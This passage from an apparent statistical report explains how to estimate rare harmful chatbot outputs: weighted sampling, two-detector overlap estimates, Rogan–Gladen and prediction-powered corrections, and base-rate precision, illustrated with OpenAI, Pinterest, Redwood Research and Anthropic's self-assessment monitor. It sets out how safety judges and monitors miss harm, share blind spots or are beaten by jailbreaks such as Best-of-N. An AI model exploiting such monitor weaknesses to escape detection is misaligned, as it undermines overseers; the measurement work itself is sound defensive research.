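*RealCompanion* (2026), a dataset of messages from long-running real conversations, avoids this mistake in another way. It has 1,227 messages drawn without regard to whether answering them requires memory of earlier ones, and 373 chosen because answering them does. It uses only the 1,227 to calculate rates describing the traffic, because a rate from the combined set would describe neither group. This is the right choice when each message's chance of being sampled is unknown. If the chances are known, weighting allows all the messages to be used.

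Weighting can't correct for conversations that had no chance of being selected. *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (Leipus, 2026) describes how platforms often send only the highest-scoring items to reviewers, who then learn nothing about the rest, however many items they label. Privacy rules and technical limits can leave similar gaps. The ChatGPT samples of Williams and colleagues exclude Temporary Chats, business accounts, traffic from outside developers, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't allow their data to be used for improving models. If people who want harmful help prefer Temporary Chats, which seems plausible, the measured rate is too low for ChatGPT as a whole.

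### The harm among unflagged conversations

Most of the uncertainty in the example comes from the single harmful conversation that reviewers found in the unflagged part. By chance, they could easily have found none or two instead, and the estimate for that part would then have been zero or 3,960.

Combining the table's two ranges in the standard way gives a range of about 9,400 to 21,300 for the total. The unflagged part contributes about 80% of the variance but only a sixth of the estimated harmful conversations. Uncertainty about this part also leaves the judge's sensitivity almost unknown. If the flagged part contains 10,000 harmful conversations, that sensitivity could be anywhere from about 48%, if the judge missed 11,000, to over 99%, if it missed 50.

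Labelling more flagged conversations would therefore help very little. A developer gets the most precise estimate of the total by giving each group labels in proportion to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the group's size and p is its harmful share. For 6,000 labels, this means about 1,060 flagged and 4,940 unflagged conversations, almost exactly the split in the example. So even with a useful judge, more than four in five labels should go to unflagged conversations. Without the judge, a simple random sample would need about 25,000 labels to be as precise.

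The reviewers could narrow the range for unflagged conversations by labeling 80,000 of them instead of 5,000. If the rate stayed the same, they would find about 16 harmful ones, and the range would shrink to roughly 1,100 to 3,200.

Another option, which needs less labeling, is to split the unflagged conversations again by score. Suppose 1,500 of the 1,980 missed conversations are among the 400,000 that scored just below the threshold. Sampling 2,500 of those and 2,500 of the other 9.5 million would cut the typical error for the unflagged part from about 1,980 to about 1,440. The lower-scoring group would still limit the precision of the estimate. If reviewers found nothing harmful in the 2,500 conversations sampled from it, the usual 95% upper bound would still be 11,400 harmful conversations in that group.

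### Pinterest's daily estimate

Pinterest's system gives each post its own sampling probability instead of using the separate parts. Dobi and colleagues measure the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts, so a rule-breaking post with 10,000 views counts 10,000 times as much as one with a single view. Each day, the system samples posts with probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A small constant added to the score keeps every post's chance above zero, and new posts without a score get a typical one.

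If post j has C_j views, draw probability p_j, and a label Y_j that is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated prevalence is

θ̂ = Σ (C_j Y_j / p_j) / Σ (C_j / p_j),

where both sums run over the day's draws. Since p_j is proportional to views times risk score, the views cancel, and each draw in effect has a weight of one over its risk score. Imagine just three draws, with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 and so weights of about 1.1, 1.1 and 100. If only one of the high-scoring posts breaks the rules, the estimate is about 1%. If only the low-scoring post does, it is about 98%. Real samples are far larger, but a few violations with very low scores can still swing a day's estimate.

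The same design would be simpler for a chatbot. A response usually has one reader, so the risk score alone could set the sampling probability.

A language model labels the sampled posts. Before Pinterest starts using a new measurement, it compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers, and afterwards people check a random part of each sample. The system has run daily for more than a year. With the same number of labels, sampling by both views and risk scores found 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations in three policy areas as sampling by views alone. Daily samples of 10,000 to 100,000 posts are typically enough to detect a weekly change of 5% to 6.5% in the prevalence. Pinterest keeps the prevalence confidential, so outsiders can judge only the method.

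Finding 11 times as many violations improves the estimate's precision less than collecting 11 times as many labels would. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, adding risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9%, nearly a fourfold increase. The confidence interval narrowed by 46%, which would otherwise take about 3.4 times as many labels.

Relying too heavily on the risk scores when sampling makes the estimate less precise. When the researchers raised the score to the fourth power, violations made up about 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A few posts with very large weights dominated each estimate, so 10,000 draws gave only as much precision as about 100 equally weighted ones.

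A less accurate risk score makes the estimate less precise but adds little bias. When the researchers made the simulated scores much worse at separating violations from other posts, the interval widened by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. This is because the weights depend on the scores the system used, even if those scores are inaccurate. But weighting does not correct wrong labels.

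### Labelling 100,000 outputs to find two failures

An earlier experiment shows how much labelling it takes to measure a good filter. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The system continued short excerpts of fan fiction by one sentence, in which no one was allowed to be injured. A language model proposed sentences, and a classifier rejected those that seemed to contain an injury. A failure was an injury that the classifier missed.

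For the test, the researchers collected 100,033 new continuations without looking for violent ones. Two people labelled each continuation, and a third settled the 391 disagreements. The labellers read everything, including the continuations that the classifier would have rejected, so the researchers could test four versions of the classifier on the same labels. Each version missed only two or three of the 2,447 continuations with an injury, but had a false-positive rate of about 25%.

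Those misses don't directly give the finished system's failure rate, because the system keeps proposing sentences until one passes. A violent excerpt may need ten attempts to produce an acceptable sentence, but it still contributes one output, like any other excerpt. Ziegler and colleagues therefore weighted each example by the inverse of the chance that a continuation of its excerpt would pass, which they estimated from 100 further continuations. After this correction, the four versions failed on an estimated 2.2 to 4.9 of every 100,000 outputs.

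More than 200,000 human labels still left a lot of uncertainty. The 95% intervals all started at zero and ended between 5.6 and 10 failures per 100,000, and the researchers thought these were probably too narrow. Labellers disagreed 391 times and there were only two or three misses, so a few labelling mistakes could also have changed the result considerably. A low failure rate on ordinary excerpts also does not mean that the classifier is hard to fool. Contractors trying to get an injury past the final version took 26 minutes on average with a special editing tool and 44 minutes without it.

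### Estimating from the overlap of two detectors

Ecologists have a method that takes less work to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. A biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If 20 of the next 100 fish they catch have marks, the marked fish seem to make up a fifth of the population, so the lake has about 500 fish.

The same arithmetic works with two detectors of harmful conversations, such as a judge and user reports. Suppose people have adjudicated everything that either detector found. The judge found 600 harmful conversations, users reported 500, and 300 appear on both lists. The judge caught 300 of the 500 that users reported, or 60%. If it also caught 60% of all harmful conversations, there are 600 / 0.6 = 1,000 in total. In general, if the detectors find n₁ and n₂ harmful conversations and share m of them, the estimate is

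N̂ = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Together the two detectors found 800 different conversations, so both missed about 200. This estimate doesn't require labeling any unflagged conversations.

The estimate assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that the judge is equally likely to catch a harmful conversation whether or not a user has reported it. This assumption often fails. Suppose there are really 2,000 harmful conversations, and 1,000 of them are in a language that the judge handles badly and whose speakers never report anything. If both detectors miss all of these, the counts are still 600, 500 and 300, which give the same estimate of 1,000. The detectors have then missed 1,200 harmful conversations, six times the 200 that the estimate implies.

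The formula can also overestimate the total. If one detector mainly catches malware and the other mainly catches poisons, they will have few cases in common even if each works very well in its own area. If they catch 600 and 500 cases, with only 100 in common, the formula gives a total of 3,000, which could be far too high.

Two language-model judges are a particularly risky pair because they may have learned from similar text and may miss the same harmful outputs. A judge and user reports differ more, but both tend to catch blatant harm and miss subtle harm. Adding a third detector can reveal some kinds of dependence, but not the conversations that all three are bound to miss.

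A random sample of unflagged conversations can reveal harmful ones that both detectors missed. If the 2,000 harmful conversations were spread among a million, a sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations would contain about six harmful ones, whereas the overlap estimate predicts one. Finding six would be a clear sign that the detectors share a blind spot, provided the reviewers can read the language of those conversations.

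### OpenAI's estimates for mental-health conversations

OpenAI released the best-known published estimates of rare, sensitive conversations in live chatbot use in October 2025. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and it also gave figures for psychosis, mania and suicide. Platformer, a technology newsletter, applied the percentages to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time and got 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million each for suicidal planning and emotional attachment.

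For how often ChatGPT answered badly in live traffic, OpenAI gave only relative changes, comparing an updated GPT-5 with the version from August 2025. It also published scores for both versions on difficult test conversations, which allow a rough comparison:

| Subject | Fall in undesired responses, live traffic | Fall in undesired responses, difficult tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 89% |
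| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% |

The test column is calculated from the published scores. On psychosis and mania, for example, undesired responses fell from 73% to 8%. For two of the three subjects, the improvement was larger on the tests than in live use. OpenAI says that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic, because it chose conversations that were likely to go wrong.

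Psychiatrists and psychologists also disagreed about which responses were desirable. They reviewed more than 1,800 responses, and their agreement ranged from 71% to 77%. A change of a few percentage points could therefore come from a different choice of clinicians. These figures cover only the quality of responses, so they don't show how reliably OpenAI detects a user in distress.

OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can change the numbers a lot, and that its estimates might change significantly. At 800 million users, an error of 0.01 percentage points adds or removes 80,000 people. The company also said it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases. It gave no sample sizes or margins of error, so readers can't tell whether 0.07% might really be 0.05% or 0.1%.

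Two later OpenAI updates contain no new prevalence estimates. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. It also described cases in which the danger becomes clear only across several of a user's conversations. To count those cases, a developer would have to sample users and read each user's conversations together.

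## Correcting the count for the judge's mistakes

A larger sample reduces sampling error, but it doesn't fix the judge's labeling mistakes. If a judge flags 2% of harmless responses, it will flag about 2% of them whether the developer samples a thousand responses or a million. The developer can correct the count if it knows how often the judge flags harmless responses and how often the judge misses harmful ones.

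### From the flag rate to the harmful rate

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, so that it flags 90% of harmful responses and 2% of harmless ones. The apparent rate is the share of all responses that it flags. Some of those flags are on harmful responses and the rest are on harmless ones, so

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

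Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

apparent rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate,

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges, estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of responses that both people and the judge have labelled.

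Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful responses and passes 98% of harmless ones. If it flags 3% of all responses, the true harmful rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. In 10,000 responses, the judge would flag 300, about 102 correctly and 198 wrongly, and miss about 11 harmful ones.

For this judge, false positives and missed harmful responses cancel out when 16.7% of responses are harmful. Above that, missed harmful responses outnumber false positives, so the raw rate is too low. A model with safety fine-tuning usually produces harmful responses much less often than that, so the raw rate will usually be too high.

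### The smallest rate a judge can measure

The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity is 0.975 instead of 0.98, the same 3% of flags gives a true rate of 0.005 / 0.875, or about 0.6%, so an error of half a percentage point halves the answer. A much larger error in the sensitivity has less effect. If the sensitivity is 0.80 instead of 0.90, the true rate is about 1.3%.

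If the judge flags only 1.5% of responses, the formula with the original specificity of 0.98 gives −0.005 / 0.88, or about −0.6%, which is impossible. A judge with a false-positive rate of 2% should flag about 2% of responses even if none are harmful. Either the sample was unusual or the judge's false-positive rate on these responses is below 2%. With a large sample, the second explanation is far more likely.

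The judge's false-positive rate therefore limits how small a harmful rate the developer can measure. Knowing the false-positive rate exactly would remove the problem, but the developer has to estimate it from harmless responses that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Here p is the apparent rate among n responses and θ is the true rate. The specificity q₀ is estimated from m₀ harmless responses, and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ harmful ones. When θ is small, the last term in the square brackets is almost zero, while the middle term is nearly at its maximum.

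Suppose the judge labels 100,000 responses, and the calibration set has 1,000 harmless responses and 100 harmful ones. The corrected rate is still 1.1%, but its 95% range runs from about 0.15% to 2.1%. Uncertainty about the judge's specificity accounts for 98% of the variance. Having the judge label another million responses would barely narrow the range, but increasing the harmless responses in the calibration set from 1,000 to 10,000 would narrow it to between 0.8% and 1.5%.

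The middle term also gives a rough minimum for the rates that a developer could tell apart from zero with this judge:

| Harmless responses labelled by people | Smallest measurable harmful rate |
|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 0.01% |

With 10,000 labels, reducing the judge's false-positive rate from 2% to 0.1% would lower the minimum to about 0.07%.

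When harm is very rare, leaving the judge out of the calculation can be better. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, people could estimate the rate to within 0.01 percentage points by labelling about 38,000 random responses. Getting the same precision by correcting the judge's count would require labelling almost 10 million harmless responses.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone, given the same number of human labels and unlimited use of the judge. For the judge in this example, it does so when the true rate is between about 2.9% and 88%. They also tested seven real judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to give a more precise estimate than human labels alone, although a judge did on an easier benchmark.

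### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the judge's average without estimating its sensitivity and specificity separately. People label a random subset of the responses, and the judge labels the same subset. The developer calculates how much higher the judge's average is than the human average, and subtracts the difference from the judge's average on the other responses:

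θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) × Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ).

Here p̂ is the judge's flag rate on the responses without human labels, and the sum is over the m responses that have them. Ŷⱼ is 1 if the judge flags response j, and Yⱼ is 1 if people call it harmful.

Suppose the judge flags 3% of 100,000 responses. People label another 2,000 responses and find 25 harmful, while the judge flags 66 of the same 2,000. The judge's count is too high by 41, or 2.05 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the harmful rate is 3% − 2.05% = 0.95%.

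The human labels alone would give 25 in 2,000, or 1.25%. PPI gives a lower figure because the judge flagged 3.3% of the subset but 3% of the other responses, which suggests that the subset has a slightly higher share of harmful responses. But PPI subtracts the full 0.3 percentage points, which is too much because it treats every extra flag as a harmful response, and most flags are wrong.

A refinement called PPI++ uses only part of that adjustment:

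θ̂ = human rate in subset + λ × (flag rate elsewhere − flag rate in subset).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about one third, which is roughly the share of the judge's flags that are correct. With that value, the estimate is 1.25% − 0.1% = 1.15%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that, in large samples with a random human-labelled subset, PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance that any standard method can achieve. In their simulations, the raw flag rate was badly biased and the corrections removed most of the bias, but Rogan–Gladen still had some bias when people labelled only about 20 of 2,000 items. With a weak judge (sensitivity and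 specificity both 0.6), the Rogan–Gladen confidence intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

The simulated rates in that work started at 10%, which is high for harmful outputs. But its variance formulas also work for rarer harm. The next table uses them to give the typical error, in percentage points, with 2,000 random human labels and unlimited labels from the example judge:

| Method | True rate 1.1% | True rate 20% |
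|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| PPI | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| PPI++ | 0.20 | 0.41 |

At a true rate of 20%, every correction roughly halves the error. At 1.1%, Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI do worse than ignoring the judge, and PPI++ does only slightly better. If one response in 10,000 were harmful, PPI++ would make 2,000 human labels about as informative as 2,008 would be without the judge. The judge is much more useful for deciding which responses people should read, as in the stratified sampling described earlier.

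PPI also requires the human-labelled subset to have the same harmful rate as the rest, at least on average. Developers often build calibration sets with plenty of harmful examples, because a random sample would contain too few to measure the judge's sensitivity. Suppose half of the calibration set is harmful. The example judge flags 46% of it, four points below the true rate, so PPI adds four points to the 3% flag rate in live traffic and estimates that 7% of outputs are harmful, when the true rate is 1.1%.

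The Rogan–Gladen correction handles this case correctly because it uses only the judge's error rates among harmful and among harmless responses, which can stay the same when the mix changes. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues where the calibration and test sets had different true rates, PPI became biased but Rogan–Gladen did not. Rogan–Gladen is therefore safer than PPI, though less precise, when the calibration set isn't a random sample of the traffic, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same.

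### Reusing the judge's error rates for another model

Human labels are expensive, so a developer may want to measure the judge once and use the result for every later model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies what happens when the judge's error rates differ between models. If a developer corrects model A's flag rate with error rates measured on model B, the corrected rate is off by

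[θ_A × (q₁,A − q₁,B) − (1 − θ_A) × (q₀,A − q₀,B)] / J_B,

where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The worse the judge, the more a difference between the models distorts the answer. With rare harm, θ_A is close to zero, so almost all of the bias comes from the difference in specificity.

Safety fine-tuning could easily cause such a difference. Suppose that before fine-tuning, 1.1% of responses are harmful and the judge's specificity is 0.98. Fine-tuning nearly halves the harmful rate, to 0.6%, but also teaches the model to explain its refusals by describing the danger. The judge wrongly flags some of these refusals, so its specificity falls to 0.975. It flags about 3% of responses both before and after fine-tuning. A developer who reuses the old specificity would conclude that fine-tuning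 had not reduced the harmful rate.

Conversely, the judge may miss more harmful answers after fine-tuning if they become more hedged but no less useful. The harmful rate then appears to fall only because the judge has become less sensitive. Safety fine-tuning tends to make models apologise more, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an experiment by H. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

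Fiedler's own test used exam questions instead of harmful requests. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions, and a judge decided from their reasoning whether they had reached the right answer. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the uncorrected scores put it 13 points behind. The judge Mistral Large recognised 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on Qwen made the estimate worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49).

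PPI++ with separate human labels for each model got the direction right, but it put Gemma 15 points ahead, with an interval that excluded the true lead of 4.8 points. In mathematics, the models were nearly tied and the judge's J didn't differ clearly between them, yet reusing the judge's error rates from Qwen put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Finding no clear difference in the judge's error rates between models is therefore weak evidence that reusing them is safe.

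Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. For harmful outputs, specificity deserves the most attention. J can stay the same if specificity falls and sensitivity rises by the same amount, but the corrected rate would still be wrong.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives more direct evidence about harm by testing four safety judges against human labels on four open models' responses to harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks. On requests without jailbreaks, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% on responses from Llama-3.1-8B to 58% on those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Half of the responses in the comparison were harmful, so guessing would score 50%.

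Those accuracies are probably much lower than the judges would get on ordinary traffic, because another judge had already flagged every response in the comparison. That removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would label correctly. The comparison still shows that accuracy on difficult cases varies with the model, and a count of rare harm depends mostly on those cases.

### How two judges can agree on 90% of responses

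Developers often defend a judge by showing that a second one usually agrees with it. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, did this after fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model to recognise and refuse jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, had labelled the model's responses to 400 harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench. A judge based on a DeepSeek model then labelled the same 400:

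| | DeepSeek judge flags it | DeepSeek judge lets it pass | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard flags it | 36 | 26 | 62 |
| Llama Guard lets it pass | 13 | 325 | 338 |
| Total | 49 | 351 | 400 |

The judges agreed on 361 responses, or 90.25%, but 325 of those were responses that both let pass. Of the 75 responses that at least one judge flagged, both flagged only 36. Two judges that flagged responses at random, at the same rates as these two, would agree about 76% of the time.

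Llama Guard flagged 15.5% of the responses as harmful, and the DeepSeek judge flagged 12.25%. These totals are fairly similar, but the DeepSeek judge did not flag 26 of the 62 responses that Llama Guard did. A developer who used only the DeepSeek judge to collect examples for the next round of fine-tuning would not get those 26. Shen and colleagues give no human labels for these responses, so we can't tell which judge was more accurate.

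The choice of judge also affects how much improvement a developer measures. Llama Guard rated the responses to 252 requests unsafe before fine-tuning and safe after it. The DeepSeek judge also rated 246 of the new responses safe, but it recorded a change from unsafe to safe in only 146 cases, because it had a higher threshold for rating a response unsafe and had often rated the original safe too.

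Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of harm, and instructions may not resolve it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges with different safety definitions. The judges could use new information, but they rarely changed their verdicts when the definition conflicted with the standard they already applied. A developer with an unusual safety policy may therefore get a count of outputs that violate a different policy.

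*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that LLM judges were better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A judge's overall sensitivity therefore depends on the mix of harms, which matters for the Rogan–Gladen correction. Suppose a judge catches 95% of violent content and 50% of dangerous financial advice. If nine in ten harmful responses in the calibration set are violent, the judge's measured sensitivity is about 90%. In live traffic with equal numbers of each, its sensitivity would be about 73%.

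Adding more judges may not correct their mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were sometimes almost unanimous about the responses to a particular request and still disagreed with the human labels. Responses that split the judges are good candidates for human review, but a unanimous verdict can also be wrong.

### When people label only the flagged responses

A developer with a limited budget may ask people to check only what the judge flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did this with more than 6,000 responses, on the grounds that most of the unflagged ones were obvious refusals. It then multiplied each attack's apparent success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that people confirmed.

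Correcting for the judge's mistakes removes false positives, which can change how attacks rank. One attack, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any response, even wrongly. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before the correction and the lowest after it.

But multiplying by precision can only lower the rate, so it never adds back the harmful responses that the judge missed. In the earlier example of 10,000 responses, reviewers would confirm 102 of the 300 flags and report a harmful rate of 1.02%, slightly below the true 1.14%. If the judge's sensitivity were 50% instead of 90%, the same 102 confirmed cases would mean that about 204 responses were harmful.

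They also cannot use their labels to work out the sensitivity. They have labelled only responses that the judge flagged, so the judge appears to have caught every harmful response (a sensitivity of 100%) and wrongly flagged every harmless one (a specificity of zero). With these figures, the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by zero. Epidemiologists call this problem verification bias, which arises when only patients who screen positive get the definitive test.

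Choosing the responses with one judge and then testing other judges on them only partly avoids the problem. This measures the other judges' sensitivity only on harm that the first judge caught, and they are probably less sensitive to the harm it missed. To correct for this, people also have to label a random sample of the responses that the first judge didn't flag, weighted as in the previous section.

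The extreme case is a judge that flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automated check that decides whether a conversation passes flagged no failures in 100 conversations. People who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. Typical problems in the batch included items that nobody had ordered and orders that wouldn't go through. These were faulty transactions, not harmful outputs, and the test conversations deliberately included many difficult situations.

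The Rogan–Gladen correction gives no useful estimate when the apparent rate is zero. If the specificity is below one, the corrected rate is negative. If the gate never flags anything, its specificity is one and its sensitivity is zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero and the true rate could be anything.

The language model behind the gate noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate passed all 220. The model's scoring form had no category for mistakes with the cart or the order confirmation, so it put almost all of them under "brand voice". The gate ignored the scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A more accurate judge would therefore not have changed the count. A developer can find this kind of fault by running known harmful responses through the whole system and checking that they appear in the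 total.

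## Why most flagged prompts are harmless when harm is rare

When harm is rare, a judge that makes few mistakes can still be wrong about nearly every conversation it flags. The share of flags that are wrong depends on how common harm is, the judge's sensitivity and its false-positive rate.

Call these π, s and f. A share π of conversations is harmful and the judge flags a share s of them, so correct flags make up πs of the traffic. The remaining 1 − π is harmless and the judge flags a share f of it, so false flags make up (1 − π)f. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

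precision = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f].

If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a judge with a sensitivity of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 78 of the harmful ones. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Only 78 of its 10,077 flags are correct, a precision of 0.77%.

Even if the judge caught every harmful conversation, only 100 of its 10,099 flags, or 0.99%, would be correct. Lowering the false-positive rate would help far more. For half of the flags to be correct, the judge could wrongly flag only 78 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, or about 1 in 12,800. For nine in ten to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 1 in 115,000.

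The same formula is easier to use as odds:

odds that a flag is correct = π/(1 − π) × s/f.

Before the judge evaluates a conversation, the odds of harm are 1 to 9,999. The ratio s/f is 78, so a flag raises the odds to 78 to 9,999. A reviewer who reads flagged conversations will find harm 77 times as often as one who reads at random, but most flagged conversations are still harmless because harm is so rare to begin with.

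This table gives the precision of a judge with 78% sensitivity:

| Harmful share of conversations | False-positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 44% | 89% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 44% | 89% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 7% | 44% |

Each time harm becomes ten times rarer, the false-positive rate has to fall about tenfold to keep the precision the same.

Computer security had this problem long before chatbots did. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small office network that writes a million log records a day. If two break-in attempts a day each leave traces in about ten records, one record in 50,000 is suspicious. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-positive rate, 58% of alarms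 are still real if the detector catches only 70% of intrusions.

A more ordinary detector, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, does much worse. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events a day, so this detector would raise 100 false alarms for at most two real ones, a precision of about 2%. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that people lose faith in an alarm well before its precision falls that low, perhaps when half of its warnings are false. He also expected the problem to get worse, because the volume of log data would keep growing, probably faster than the number of intrusions.

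### Better safety training can make a monitor look worse

Suppose a monitor checks conversations for harmful outputs, again with 78% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. Before safety fine-tuning, 1,000 of every million conversations contain a harmful output. Fine-tuning cuts this to 100, and the monitor stays the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful conversations | 1,000 | 100 |
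| Correct flags | 780 | 78 |
| False flags | 9,990 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 7.2% | 0.77% |

Harm has fallen by 90%, but the number of flags has fallen by only about 6%, from 10,770 to 10,077. A developer who tracked flags would think little had changed, and one who tracked precision might think the monitor had broken.

Fine-tuning may also change the monitor's error rates. The harmful outputs that remain are probably subtler than those fine-tuning removed, so the monitor may catch a smaller share of them. If it caught 50%, then 0.5% of its flags would be correct.

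None of this applies to a monitor that flags harmful requests. People will presumably keep asking for malware after the model learns to refuse, so the prevalence of harmful requests stays roughly the same.

### Anthropic's self-assessment

The 78% and the 1% in these examples come from a real system. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude check its own conversations for misuse. After each response, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then records whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, how urgently a person should review it, and a one-sentence reason. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

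On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier also flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is itself a language model with a longer set of instructions, so the 78% measures agreement between two automated methods. It would equal the true sensitivity only if the stronger classifier made no mistakes.

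The difference could be large. Suppose there are 200 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier finds 100 of them, with no false flags. Self-assessment finds 78 of those 100, so its measured sensitivity is 78%. Its true sensitivity is 39% if it misses all of the other 100 and 89% if it catches them all, but in the second case the comparison counts those 100 correct flags as false positives. The second case is plausible because Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

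According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic trained self-assessment on examples written by Claude Mythos Preview. If the stronger classifier uses the same model or a closely related one, the 78% partly measures how closely self-assessment imitates the model that wrote its training examples.

The article also gives results for four sizes of model. At a 1% false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, these models would have precisions of 0.16% and 0.95%. Although the largest model catches six times as many violations, more than 99% of its flags would still be wrong, as expected from Axelsson's argument. The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and requests that might break Anthropic's rules are probably more common. At a prevalence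 of 1%, the Fable 5 figures would give a precision of 44%.

Anthropic makes these flags more useful by grouping them. 凤凰网 reports that the system sorts the flags by customer each night, and that accounts with several high-risk flags in one day go to the safety team. Suppose a million users have 20 conversations each, and 100 of them are abusers whose conversations are all harmful. If false flags are independent, an ordinary user has a 0.1% chance of getting three or more, so about 1,000 ordinary users reach that number, along with nearly all the abusers. The precision per account is then about 9%. If harmful conversations were just as rare but scattered across users, the precision per conversation would be less than 1%.

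False flags are not independent, however. The judge may repeatedly flag harmless prompts from a toxicologist or a crime novelist, and grouping flags by account then puts these users at the top of the list.

### Choosing a threshold

Most judges that assign a score can trade missed harm for false flags. The developer picks a threshold, and the judge flags everything that scores above it. Here are four made-up settings of one judge, for a million conversations with 100 harmful ones:

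| Threshold | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Medium | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| High | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| Very high | 20 | 10 | 67% |

The averages overstate the accuracy of the extra flags. Going from the high threshold to the medium one adds 28 correct flags and 9,499 false ones, so only about one in 340 of the added flags is correct.

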